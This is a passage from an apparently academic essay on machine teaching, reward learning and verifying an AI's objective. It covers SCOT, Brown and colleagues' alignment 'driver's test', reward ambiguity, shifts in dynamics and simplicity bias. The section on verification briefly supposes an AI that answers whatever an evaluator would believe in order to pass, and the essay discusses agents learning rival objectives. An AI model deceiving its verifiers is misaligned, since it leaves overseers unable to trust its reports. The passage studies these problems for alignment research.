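Suppose the teacher demonstrates from the bottom right, going left twice and then up. The agent passes directly below the grey cell, where it could have gone up and then left in the same number of moves. A learner can conclude only that w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ w₀. Weights of −1 for white and −2 for grey fit this demonstration, but an agent with those weights that starts in the top right goes straight through the grey cell. A demonstration from the top right yields both inequalities that define the class. Infinitely many rewards still satisfy them, including (−1, −3) and (−1, −1000), but all of them lead to the teacher's policy from every cell.

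### Choosing demonstrations by set cover

Choosing demonstrations is then a covering problem, like choosing a teaching set. Each demonstration covers some of the inequalities that define the equivalence class, and the teacher wants to cover them all with as few demonstrations as possible. Brown and Niekum call their algorithm Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT. It has five steps:

1. Find the optimal policy for the teacher's reward and compute μ(s, a) for every state and action.
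2. Write down all the inequalities that define the policy's equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant ones. For each inequality, a linear program checks whether the others already imply it.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations by following the policy from every possible starting state, and record which of the remaining inequalities each candidate enforces.
5. Pick the candidate that enforces the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

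In the grid, step 3 leaves two inequalities, and the algorithm stops after one demonstration from the top right because it covers both. Brown and Niekum claim that, for error-free demonstrations, SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest possible set of demonstrations. That constant is normally the guarantee for a related problem, covering as much as possible with a fixed number of sets. When every inequality must be covered, the standard guarantee for greedy selection is weaker and worsens with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

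SCOT was a response to an algorithm that Cakmak and Lopes proposed in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012). As Brown and Niekum describe it, the earlier algorithm measures how uncertain the learner still is about the reward by the volume of the set of weight vectors that fit the demonstrations so far. It estimates this volume by sampling random vectors, with each weight between −1 and 1, and counting how many fit. It keeps adding the demonstration that shrinks the volume most until it falls below a threshold the user chooses.

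The grey-cell grid shows how hard it is to choose that threshold. With two weights, the cube is a square. The demonstration from the bottom right leaves 12.5% of the square, and the equivalence class of the whole policy occupies about 4.9%. With a 15% threshold, the teacher could stop after that demonstration, which is too early. With a 3% threshold, she would never stop, because no demonstration of this policy can shrink the set below about 4.9%.

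A more serious flaw is that the measured uncertainty can fall to zero while a whole subspace of rewards remains. Suppose that actions a and b are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both. One demonstration implies w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 and the other implies the reverse, so together they imply

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) = 0

The weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice through the cube. With two weights the slice is a piece of a line, with three it is a piece of a plane, and with k it can have k − 1 dimensions. A slice has no volume, which meets the algorithm's condition for having nothing left to teach. In Brown and Niekum's example, the algorithm stops before the learner has any evidence about how red cells compare with grey ones or what to do from the top right corner.

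Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single pair of a state and an action. The learner inferred the most likely reward function from the pairs and planned with it. The averages were:

| How the teacher chose the pairs | Pairs shown | Policy loss | States with a wrong action | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |
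| SCOT without removing redundant inequalities | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| At random from the optimal policy | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | none |
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million sample points | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | almost 3 hours |

With about 17 pairs from a grid of 81 cells, SCOT's learner chose correctly in more than 99% of states. The learner that saw random pairs chose wrongly in a tenth of states, but its loss was still small, which suggests that most of its mistakes did little harm. A teacher whose target is low policy loss tolerates such mistakes.

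SCOT also provides a benchmark for learners that ask questions, since a teacher who knows the policy should need no more demonstrations than a learner needs queries. Brown and Niekum compared several ways of choosing which state to ask about on 100 random 10-by-10 grids. Choosing the state where the learner risked the largest policy loss came close to the benchmark, while choosing the state where it was least sure of the right action ended up no better than choosing at random.

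A learner can also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Brown and Niekum give the example of a row of orange, white and black cells and a single demonstration that fits several policies. A standard Bayesian learner treats these policies as equally likely. Their modified learner assumes that the teacher picked an informative demonstration, and concludes that orange and black are equally good, because a teacher with a preference between them would have shown a different path. This conclusion is reliable only if the assumption about the teacher is correct. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, with 50 random reward functions, the modified learner needed fewer demonstrations than the standard one.

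### Testing for the right behaviour

Brown and Niekum's case for teaching the equivalence class relies on a proposition that every reward function in the class has zero policy loss, unless it gives all states the same reward. The grid provides a counterexample. If white cells have reward 0 and the grey cell has reward −1, both inequalities hold, so the teacher's policy is optimal. But an agent that wanders among the white cells forever is also optimal, because it gains nothing by finishing. If every step really has a negative reward, that agent does badly.

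Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use this kind of reward to explain why membership of the equivalence class is not enough. They want a short "driver's test" that a human can give to any robot, and they define alignment by behaviour: a robot is exactly aligned in an environment if, from every state, its policy earns as much of the human's reward as any policy could. The aligned reward set contains the reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal for the human's reward as well. To be sure that a robot's weights w′ belong to it, the tester can check a strict version of Ng and Russell's inequalities,

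w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every action a that is optimal for the human and every action b that is not. In the grid this requires w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539 w₀, which excludes both the wanderer's reward and the reward that is zero everywhere.

Their Theorem 1 covers four kinds of query that allow exact verification. The tester can ask for the robot's reward weights, which takes one query. She can ask for its reward in particular states, which takes at most k answers for k features, because the weights then follow from linear equations. She can ask how highly it values states and actions, which takes at most k(d + 1) answers, where d is the largest number of states that an action can lead to. Or she can ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers, since each preference gives one inequality. On a small island grid, where the human's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary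 cell and −50 for water, two such questions are enough: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary cells, and whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water.

All four queries are about the robot's rewards, values or preferences. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can only watch the robot's actions, no finite number of observations gives exact verification, even in a finite environment, because a robot that acts partly at random may happen to choose well every time.

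Theorem 1 also assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that is best under some reward function. It further assumes that this reward function is linear in features that the human knows and shares. Rationality alone excludes no policy, since every policy is optimal for the zero reward. Combined with the shared features, it lets the tester infer what the robot would do in states she never asked about. The robot's answers must also be true, because Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, could pass without being aligned. So although alignment is defined only by behaviour, this short test of it works by revealing information about the robot's objective, and it assumes that the robot has an objective of a known form.

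In practice the tests did well when these assumptions roughly held. Brown and colleagues used heuristics for robots that reveal only their actions. One was to check what the robot would do in each state along SCOT's demonstrations, which was nearly perfectly accurate on random grids. In a simulated driving task, where a program with a known reward function stood in for the human, the best tests classified every case correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

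### Which ambiguities are harmless

When several rewards fit the data, whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general criterion for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose a source of data reveals f(R) when the true reward is R, and the user wants to compute g(R), for example an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. They assume unlimited data, so more data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity.

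Two changes to a reward function are harmless for anyone who wants an optimal policy, in any environment. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant:

R₂ = c · R₁, with c > 0

Potential shaping applies to rewards that may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. It uses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends:

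R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it carries an extra factor of γ and cancels the gain. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and no choice of actions can change that. The cancellation doesn't depend on where actions lead, so R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Because these rival objectives agree in every situation, the behavioural view is plainly right about them as far as the task is concerned.

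Other ambiguities matter for some uses. If a person ranks trajectories without mistakes, the learner finds out their order but not how far apart they are in value. Knowing that A is better than B and B better than C doesn't settle whether to take B for certain or an even chance of A or C, so perfect rankings may not be enough where actions have uncertain results. If the person makes more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value, the learner can estimate the size of the difference from the error rate, but only if the mistakes follow the pattern the learner assumes.

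Demonstrations by an optimal agent are consistent with more reward functions than data from almost any other source that Skalse and colleagues consider. But nearly all of this ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to find an optimal policy for the same environment. Most kinds of data, apart from error-free rankings, are good enough for that purpose. This strongly supports teaching behaviour, provided the environment stays fixed.

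### Acceptable outputs without a reward function

A learner may not need to settle on a reward function. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) considers a learner that has to pick a good response to a prompt from several candidates produced by a generative model. The learner trains on prompts with k candidates each, where every candidate is labelled good or bad.

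To determine which classes of reward function make this possible, they define a number called the alignment dimension. Take d pairs of responses, each pair with its prompt. There are 2^d ways to label one response in each pair good and the other bad. If the class contains a reward function for each of these ways, it shatters the pairs. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs. They prove (Theorem 1) that the learner can succeed with probability as close to 1 as desired exactly when the alignment dimension is finite.

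Suppose every prompt has two possible responses, a cautious one that is always acceptable and a bold one that is acceptable for some prompts but not others, with no pattern. The learner cannot work out from any finite sample where the bold response is acceptable, so it cannot identify the reward function. The alignment dimension is still 0, because the cautious response is never the bad one in a pair. Without any training, the learner can return the cautious response if it is among the candidates and the bold one otherwise. The response it returns is acceptable whenever any candidate is.

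For the general case, Hanneke and colleagues train a comparator on pairs in which one response is good and the other bad, then hold a tournament among the candidates and return the one with the most wins. If the comparator makes no mistakes on such pairs, each good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat at most the other bad ones, so a good response wins. The number of candidates has to be at least

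k ≥ (1/p) · ln(2/ε)

where p is the lowest probability with which the model produces a good response and ε is the failure rate that the user will accept. With p at 20% and ε at 5%, 19 candidates are enough. The number of training prompts grows roughly in proportion to k²d/ε.

The result assumes that rewards are either good or bad, the labels are correct, and the true reward function belongs to the known class. It also assumes that the model produces a good response with probability at least p on practically every prompt, and that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. It therefore bounds how hard it is to find acceptable outputs for familiar kinds of prompt. The procedure uses the model as a source of candidate responses, so it would work equally well whatever the model's objective, as long as good responses remained frequent enough.

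### When the dynamics change

Which rewards belong to the same equivalence class depends on the environment. The feature totals μ(s, a) depend on where actions lead, so if an action starts to lead to different states, Ng and Russell's inequalities change. Two rewards that were equivalent may then have different optimal actions.

Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, ask when one demonstration can teach several learners at once. In their example, action a leads from state 1 to state 2, and action b leads from state 1 to state 3. From state 2, action a leads to state 4 and action b to state 5. An agent that reaches state 3, 4 or 5 stays there forever, earning 1 per step in state 3, nothing in state 4 and 2 per step in state 5. Every action works for agent A. For agent B, action a in state 1 works only with some fixed probability, and when it fails, B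 stays in state 1.

Let γ be 0.9 and let B's attempts succeed 5% of the time. Arriving in state 5 is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and arriving in state 3 is worth 10. A reaches state 5 in two steps, which is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 from state 1, while going to state 3 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. So A should choose a. For B, trying a until it works is worth only about 5.6, so B should choose b. (The switch comes at a success rate of (1 − γ)/γ, or about 11%. Lopes and Melo print a somewhat higher threshold, apparently because they leave out the discount on the step to state 3.)

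Raising the reward in state 5 from 2 to 20 leaves A's best policy unchanged, so no demonstration in A's environment can distinguish the two rewards. In B's environment the best actions differ, because under the higher reward trying a until it works is worth about 56, compared with 9 for b. A learner taught in A's environment could have acquired either reward. If action a later became as unreliable as it is for B, a learner with the higher reward would keep trying it, and would get 5.6 by the true reward instead of the 9 it could get from b.

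Having B copy A's behaviour in full would not help either. B would choose action a in state 1 and infer a reward that makes this worthwhile. This reward would be the wrong objective, because B would behave differently with the right one. Lopes and Melo conclude that one demonstration can teach both agents a reward only if that reward gives both the same optimal policy. They contrast this with earlier results on classification, where more examples could always make up for differences between learners. In a simulation of teaching people to brush their teeth, one learner could not hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. When both learners were shown the demonstration suited to one of them, the average loss was 4% or 50% of the attainable value, depending on whose demonstration it was.

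How much a change in the dynamics can worsen a learner's results depends on what it took from the demonstrations. Lopes and Melo show that if the learner simply repeats the actions it saw, its results worsen at most in proportion to the change in transition probabilities, multiplied by a factor of γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9. There is no such limit for a learner that makes a new plan from an inferred reward. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and each is truly worth 1. A reward of 101 for X and −99 for Y has the same average, so it fits the training environment equally well. If the probability of X rises to 60%, the true average is still 1, but the average under the second reward is 21. Larger numbers in place of 101 and −99 could put that average arbitrarily far from the true one.

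Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever the dynamics of two environments differ, one can choose any expected values for the second, and some reward function will produce them while still fitting the first perfectly. The theorem applies to rewards that may depend on the next state, and it establishes that such rivals exist, not how often a real learning method would pick one. Restricting rewards to the current state would rule out the rival with 101 and −99, but not the one in Lopes and Melo's example, where the rewards already depend only on the current state.

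### Where the view is right

Matching behaviour is enough for a task if the dynamics and the available actions are the same in use as in teaching, and the demonstrations determine the right action in every situation that will arise. A robot arm that repeats one job in a closed cell may come close to this. Identifying its reward function would give the designer no information she could use.

She can also widen the taught domain until it covers deployment. Brown and colleagues suggest that, if she can list the environments where the system will work, she could intersect their aligned reward sets, since any reward in the intersection is safe in all of them. For example, if the other rewards were known, demonstrations from both A's and B's environments would confine the reward in state 5 to between about 1.1 and 3.2, which excludes 20. Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build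 environments at will needs only two to verify a rational robot approximately across all environments with the same states and reward.

As long as the mill always runs, the operator of the sluice gate does not need to know whether her controller serves the mill or prevents floods. But if a system may face conditions that its teaching did not cover, matching the taught behaviour does not determine what it will do in them.

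## The view that the learner's own preferences close the gap

Several hypotheses can fit what a system was taught, and its behaviour in other situations depends on which one it has learned. The arguments so far allow it to have learned any of them. Goldman and Kearns's learner keeps every consistent hypothesis, and Friedl and colleagues assume that training may output any capable agent. Critics reply that nobody trains such a learner. A neural network ends its training with one set of weights and therefore computes one function. If the learner reliably prefers some hypotheses to others, the teacher has to rule out only the rivals that the learner doesn't rank below the target.

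### Learners that rank hypotheses

Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, study learners that assume the teacher chooses helpful examples. Their example is the mirror image of Goldman and Kearns's hard class. One rule rejects every input, and for each of the n inputs, another rule accepts only that input. A teacher normally needs all n examples to teach the reject-all rule. But a teacher with any other rule in mind could have shown the one input it accepts, so a learner that knows this can conclude from a single negative example that the target is the reject-all rule.

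Subset teaching turns this reasoning into a procedure. It starts with the smallest ordinary teaching sets for every rule. It then replaces each rule's sets with their smallest subsets that are not contained in any other rule's sets, and repeats this until the sets stop changing. Teacher and learner can both carry it out without agreeing on a code beforehand.

Zilles and colleagues prove that two examples are then enough for any monomial, however many variables there are. For the rule "variable 1 off, variables 2 and 5 on", the teacher earlier used five examples. Now she needs only the first two, 01001 and 01111, which are both positive. Eight monomials fit both examples, because the rule may include or leave out each of the three variables that stay the same. The learner picks the monomial with all three, since a helpful teacher would have varied any variable that didn't matter. In the ordinary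 model, the class of all monomials over m variables has a teaching dimension of 2^m if it includes the contradictory monomial, which rejects everything. With 30 variables, the number of examples needed therefore falls from more than a billion to two.

The weakness of subset teaching is that an extra correct example can leave the learner unable to identify the rule. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The teacher can convey "yes from 2" by showing a no at 1, and "yes from 3" by showing a yes at 3. A learner that receives both examples cannot tell which rule the teacher meant, because both rules fit. Real systems are trained on far more than a minimal set of chosen examples, so subset teaching describes their training poorly.

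Recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues also introduce, avoids the problem. In each round, it sets aside the rules that are easiest to teach among those remaining, until none is left. The teacher then has to distinguish a rule only from others in the same round or in later rounds. In effect, the learner prefers rules from later rounds. The two-example result for monomials still holds, with an order that starts from those with the fewest conditions. Among the monomials that fit the examples, the learner therefore chooses the one with the most conditions, which is the opposite of preferring short rules.

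Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching*, start directly from a ranking, which they describe as a kind of bias. When several hypotheses fit, the learner chooses one to which it prefers no other. If C is the class and h the target, then

number of examples needed for h = TD(h, C without the hypotheses ranked below h)

The best possible ranking does exactly as well as recursive teaching for finite classes and can do much better for infinite ones. Suppose the sluice gate's threshold can be any real number, which makes its teaching dimension infinite. If the learner prefers the highest threshold that fits, the teacher can show the gate opening at exactly the target level, and this one example identifies the rule. Recursive teaching fails here because it has to start from a rule with a finite teaching set, and no threshold has one. Gao and colleagues also show that six examples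 are enough to teach any half-space (the region on one side of a flat boundary) in any number of dimensions.

It is still unknown how many examples a well-chosen ranking can save in general. Simon and Telle call it a big open problem whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most proportional to the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The best upper bound so far grows with the square of the VC dimension.

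These results are about the best ranking for teaching, but a designer may not get to choose the ranking. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) comes closer to her situation. It fixes the learner's preferences and starting hypothesis, then measures how many examples a teacher needs to steer the learner to the target.

### The coin and the exit with a ranking learner

In the coin example with 92 candidates, "coin" took 90 examples to teach because of the 90 rules of the form "coin, except in s". Suppose the learner prefers rules without exceptions but has no preference between "coin" and "exit". The teacher shows the agent going to the coin in (4, 7), which eliminates "exit" and the rule whose exception is (4, 7). The other 89 exception rules still fit, but the learner prefers "coin" to all of them, so one example is enough. "Exit" also takes one example now, and each exception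 rule still takes two. With the same ranking, one example also teaches "coin" when the positions can be any whole numbers, where it previously had no finite teaching set.

If the teacher can show only the ten situations in which the coin lies at the exit, the learner's ranking of "coin" against "exit" determines which one it learns. A learner that prefers "coin" learns it from these examples but would have chosen it without any, while one that prefers "exit" ends up with "exit" even after all ten. A learner with no preference between the two is indifferent, as Friedl and colleagues assume.

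The same holds for any set R of reachable situations if the learner strictly ranks all hypotheses. Examples from R cannot separate hypotheses that agree throughout R, so the learner can only end up with the highest-ranked hypothesis in such a group. A ranking can make up for a limit on the number of examples, but when the examples needed to separate the hypotheses lie outside R, it replaces them with an assumption about the learner.

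Recursive teaching makes "coin" the learner's default, but this ranking comes from the list of candidates and is no evidence that a trained agent prefers coins. The method sets aside "exit" and the exception rules first, because each takes two examples to teach, and leaves "coin" until last. If the 90 exceptions had been exceptions to "exit" instead, "exit" would have been the hardest rule to teach and would have become the default.

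### Linear learners that choose one set of weights

For some learners, we can calculate the preference exactly. Liu and Zhu consider linear learners that choose the weights θ that minimise a regularised loss,

Σ loss(xᵢ · θ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The sum measures how badly the weights fit the examples, and the last term penalises large weights. Such a learner can identify a real-valued threshold exactly from two examples placed at equal distances on either side of it. Infinitely many thresholds fit both examples, but a support vector machine returns the midpoint.

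The table shows how many examples it takes to teach each of Liu and Zhu's two targets, the exact weights and the decision boundary. The middle column gives the formulas' values when the penalty term λ‖θ\*‖² is 9. Some learners have an offset, a constant that moves the boundary away from the origin. For these learners, θ\* means the weights without the offset.

| Learner | Exact weights | Exact weights if λ‖θ\*‖² = 9 | Decision boundary |
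|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, no offset | 1 | 1 | not applicable |
| Support vector machine, no offset | λ‖θ\*‖², rounded up | 9 | 1 |
| Logistic regression, no offset | λ‖θ\*‖² / 0.2785, rounded up | 33 | 1 |
| Ridge regression with offset | 2 | 2 | not applicable |
| Support vector machine with offset | 2 × (λ‖θ\*‖² / 2, rounded up) | 10 | 2 |
| Logistic regression with offset | 2 × (λ‖θ\*‖² / 0.557, rounded up) | 34 | 2 |

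The exact-weight figures for the last two learners may be one too high, because Liu and Zhu's upper and lower bounds differ slightly for those learners. Ridge regression predicts numbers, so it has no decision boundary. It needs few examples because a numerical label can convey how large the weights should be, which a yes-or-no label cannot.

The entry for the support vector machine without an offset is easy to check with one input feature. Let λ be 1 and the target weight 3. With y = 1 for yes and −1 for no, the loss on an example is 1 − yxθ, or zero once yxθ reaches 1. At the minimum, the pull of the examples on the weight must balance the pull of the penalty, so

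λθ = Σ gᵢyᵢxᵢ

where each gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is positive only if yᵢxᵢθ is at most 1. Multiplying both sides by θ gives λθ² on the left. On the right, each example contributes at most 1, so n examples can never produce a weight with λθ² greater than n. A weight of 3 therefore requires at least nine.

Nine are also enough. If the teacher shows x = 1/3 with the answer yes nine times, the learner minimises

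9 · max(1 − θ/3, 0) + θ²/2

This has slope θ − 3 below θ = 3, so it falls until 3 and rises after it, which puts the minimum at 3. If the teacher cares only about the boundary, she can show x = 1 once with the answer yes, which gives a weight of 1. Weights of 1 and 3 both give the answer yes to every positive number and no to every negative one.

This is a small, precise model of the difference between internals and behaviour. The weights 1 and 3 produce the same behaviour in every situation and differ only inside the system, yet a teacher who knows the learning rule and the value of λ can choose between them.

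The comparison with an AI system's objective is limited in three ways. Multiplying the weights by 3 does not change what the classifier is for, whereas two internal objectives that produce the same behaviour might differ in more than scale. The learning problem in this example has a single minimum, whereas the result of training a deep network usually depends on its random starting weights and the order of the examples. Liu and Zhu also let the teacher construct any example she likes.

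If we drop that last assumption, the same learner's bias can select a rival. Suppose an agent must go left or right. The first input feature is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The second is 2 if the exit is on the right and −2 if it is on the left, with larger values because the exit is easier to see. While coin and exit are on the same side, every example is either (1, 2) with the answer "right" or (−1, −2) with the answer "left". The balance equation then makes the learned weights a multiple of (1, 2), however many examples there are. When the coin is on the left and the exit on the right, the input is (−1, 2). With weights (1, 2) the score is −1 + 4 = 3, so the agent goes right, to the exit. The penalty on large weights has favoured the more visible feature, even though "coin" also fits the data perfectly.

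The designer could correct this by penalising the exit's weight more heavily. If its penalty is a times the coin's, the weights become a multiple of (1, 2/a) and the score is −1 + 4/a, which is negative when a is above 4, so the agent goes to the coin. But this works only if the designer knows which input is the rival and can adjust its weight separately.

### What a preference for simplicity selects

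A neural network has no such explicit penalty on each rival, but researchers have found that it tends to learn simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes one explanation. Many more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so random weights produce simple functions far more often. In some of the work the paper reviews, a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. The strength of the bias depends on the network's set-up, and it weakens as the network moves towards a "chaotic" regime.

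Suppose training picks among the functions that fit all the data in proportion to these probabilities. The odds between any two of them are then the same as before training, as in the Bayesian calculation for rivals that agree on the reachable situations. If each extra bit of description halves a function's probability, a function ten bits simpler than its rival is 1,024 times as likely to be picked.

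This kind of learner assigns probabilities to rules instead of ranking them strictly, so the single coin example is less conclusive. If it takes 5 bits to state that there is an exception and about 6.5 more to name which of the 90 it is, each exception rule is about 2,900 times less likely than "coin". But 89 of them remain after the first example, with a combined probability of about 3%, and each further example rules out only one.

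Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out which of several fitting functions a learner would choose if it compressed its data as well as possible. It would have to describe a model and then use that model to encode the labels. With N training examples, it would choose the model p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that result from its imperfect predictions. With little data, the cost of the model dominates and a crude rule wins. As N grows, a more complex model can pay for itself through better predictions.

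One of their examples is a network that has to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. It could use the background, which is simple but unreliable, or the shape of the bird, which is more complex but works in any setting. The network switches from background to shape when

N = (L_shape − L_background) / (D_background − D_shape)

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.10 excess bits per label, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and uses 0.01. The learner then switches to the shape rule at 900/0.09 = 10,000 photographs. But if every water bird in the training data is over water and every land bird is over land, the two rules predict equally well. The denominator is then zero, so the learner keeps the shorter background rule however many photographs it sees.

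More data can also make the learner abandon a robust rule. Suppose a third model infers a photograph's source from other clues and then uses whatever predicts best for that source. If this model takes 10,000 bits to describe and wastes none in prediction, it replaces the shape rule at 9,000/0.01 = 900,000 photographs. The learner may then fail on photographs from an unfamiliar source. With these numbers, it uses the shape rule only between 10,000 and 900,000 photographs.

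Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the answer, and added watermarks that were more predictive but required the network to memorise many patterns. They report that the networks moved through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor. This supports the theory in a setting where the researchers designed all the clues. The theory treats the learner as an ideal compressor, and L(p) depends on the learner's building blocks, which may already contain knowledge about the task.

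### Whether the bias favours the intended objective

The learner's preferences close the gap only if they favour the objective that the designer intended, and a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee this. In the bird example, that preference favours the background. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes simplicity bias as favouring simpler hypotheses even when more complex and potentially more robust ones fit the data equally well. "Go to the coin" and "go to the exit" are about equally short in English, but which is simpler for a network depends on how easily it can detect the two objects, not on what the designer intended.

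*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a related gap in explanations of why neural networks generalise well. Classical learning theory defines simplicity for whole classes of models and proves that it is connected to successful generalisation. Newer explanations attribute simplicity to individual models, but without such a proof. Even a proof of the classical kind would cover only new cases from the same source as the training data. For example, an agent that has learned "exit" generalises perfectly to new situations in which the coin lies at the exit.

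The designer also cannot use examples that fit both objectives to find out which one the bias has favoured, because a learner that preferred the wrong one would have performed just as well on them.

Defenders of the view can reply that researchers can study a learner's bias on other tasks where the right answer is known. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists several earlier ways to measure it, including how close to linear a network's decision boundary is and how much its accuracy differs between reliable and spurious features. These methods need carefully controlled datasets, so the paper proposes a frequency-based measure and examines how the role of the bias differs between image tasks. A designer could similarly train many small agents in mazes where two objects are always in the same place, then separate the objects and record which one each agent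 goes to. Such evidence bears on the indifference assumption because it can show that training favours some of the hypotheses that fit the data over others.

Evidence from the practice tasks still has to apply to the real one, and a bias that suits one kind of task may not suit another. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* mentions an argument that networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, are nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for learning from tables of data. In teaching theory's terms, the learner's ranking is now the unknown hypothesis and the practice tasks are the examples. Two rankings can agree on every practice task but disagree on whether "coin" ranks above "exit". For example, an agent that always went to the movable object in the mazes may have preferred movable objects, or it may have preferred brighter ones.

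This view is most convincing when the practice tasks closely resemble the real one and their rival objectives differ in the same ways. Developers can also repeat such experiments from many random starting points and measure how often training produces each result, rather than assume what it may produce. But a designer who can separate the coin from the exit to measure the bias can usually add the same situations to the training data, and the result then depends less on the bias.

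## The view that more varied environments close the gap

"Coin" and "exit" fitted the same ten examples because the coin always lay at the exit. An obvious remedy is to move the coin. Once the teacher can show a situation such as (4, 7), one example separates the two rules, even for a learner that would have preferred "exit". On this view, designers should add reachable situations until every rival objective that matters leads to different behaviour in at least one of them.

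Most of the theory behind this view comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Infinitely many reward functions can explain an agent's behaviour in a single environment. Several theorems describe how many of these remain possible when an observer watches the same agent, or agents with the same reward, in more than one environment.

### Choosing environments that reveal a reward

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the ambiguity into two parts. The first, representational unidentifiability, is between reward functions that produce the same behaviour in every possible environment, and so are only different ways of writing down the same incentives. The second, experimental unidentifiability, is between reward functions that produce the same behaviour in the environment the observer has seen but would produce different behaviour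 in another. Experiments can remove only the second.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or another cell, y, is also rewarding but less so. The experimenter moves the walls to find out which is true.

Suppose the agent collects a reward on every step it spends at x or y, the other cells give nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the original maze, x and y are both four steps away in opposite directions. The agent goes to x, so y is worth no more than x. The experimenter then adds walls that put x 11 steps away, and the agent goes to y. Arriving n steps later multiplies a reward's value by 0.9^n, so this choice makes sense only if

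0.9⁴ · R(y) ≥ 0.9¹¹ · R(x), or R(y) ≥ 0.48 · R(x)

The two mazes together rule out the hypothesis that only x matters and show that the reward at y is between 48% and 100% of the reward at x. If the agent still goes to x when x is ten steps away, the upper limit drops to 53%. Mazes of this kind can't narrow the range any further, because distances change in whole steps.

An experimenter who can set the dynamics freely can do better. In Amin and Singh's method, she first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. She pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair, which shows which one it prefers. She can test every pair in the same experiment, so with 100 states she needs seven rounds to find the best and seven more to find the worst. In each remaining state, she then lets the agent choose between staying there and taking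 a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. She adjusts α until the agent switches, which shows where the state lies between worst and best. Six rounds of halving the range fix this to within 1% for all the states at once, for a total of about 20 experiments.

This procedure identifies the agent's reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, provided that the reward depends only on the state. It assumes that the agent behaves optimally and has the same reward in every environment. It also excludes an agent whose reward is the same in every state, since any behaviour would be optimal for it, including imitating an agent with a real preference.

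Real experimenters can't build any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed list. She picks each environment to shrink the set of rewards consistent with the observed behaviour as much as possible in the worst case. They tried this on ten-by-ten grids with movable walls, where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest 0. With any single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of some cell by more than 5. They report that a well-chosen series of mazes was effective. But no choice from the list can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment on it.

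### Learning a person's reward over many tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) applies the idea to an AI agent that works for one person on many tasks. The person's reward in each task is the sum of two parts. One is specific to the task and known to the agent, such as a reward for parking the car. The other is the same in every task and unknown to the agent, such as the person's concern for pedestrians and other drivers.

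If the agent can choose the tasks, it can learn the unknown part of the reward from a few demonstrations. For each state, it sets up a choice between staying there and moving to a reference state worth zero. It then adjusts the known task reward for staying and observes what the person does. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. The known task rewards also determine the scale, so only an added constant remains unknown. The person has to behave optimally in every demonstration.

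The agent usually has to take tasks as they come. In this version it proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short of the best by more than ε. The agent keeps a region of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Every mistake rules out about half of the region. If the reward has d unknown components, Amin and colleagues show that the agent makes at most

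2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

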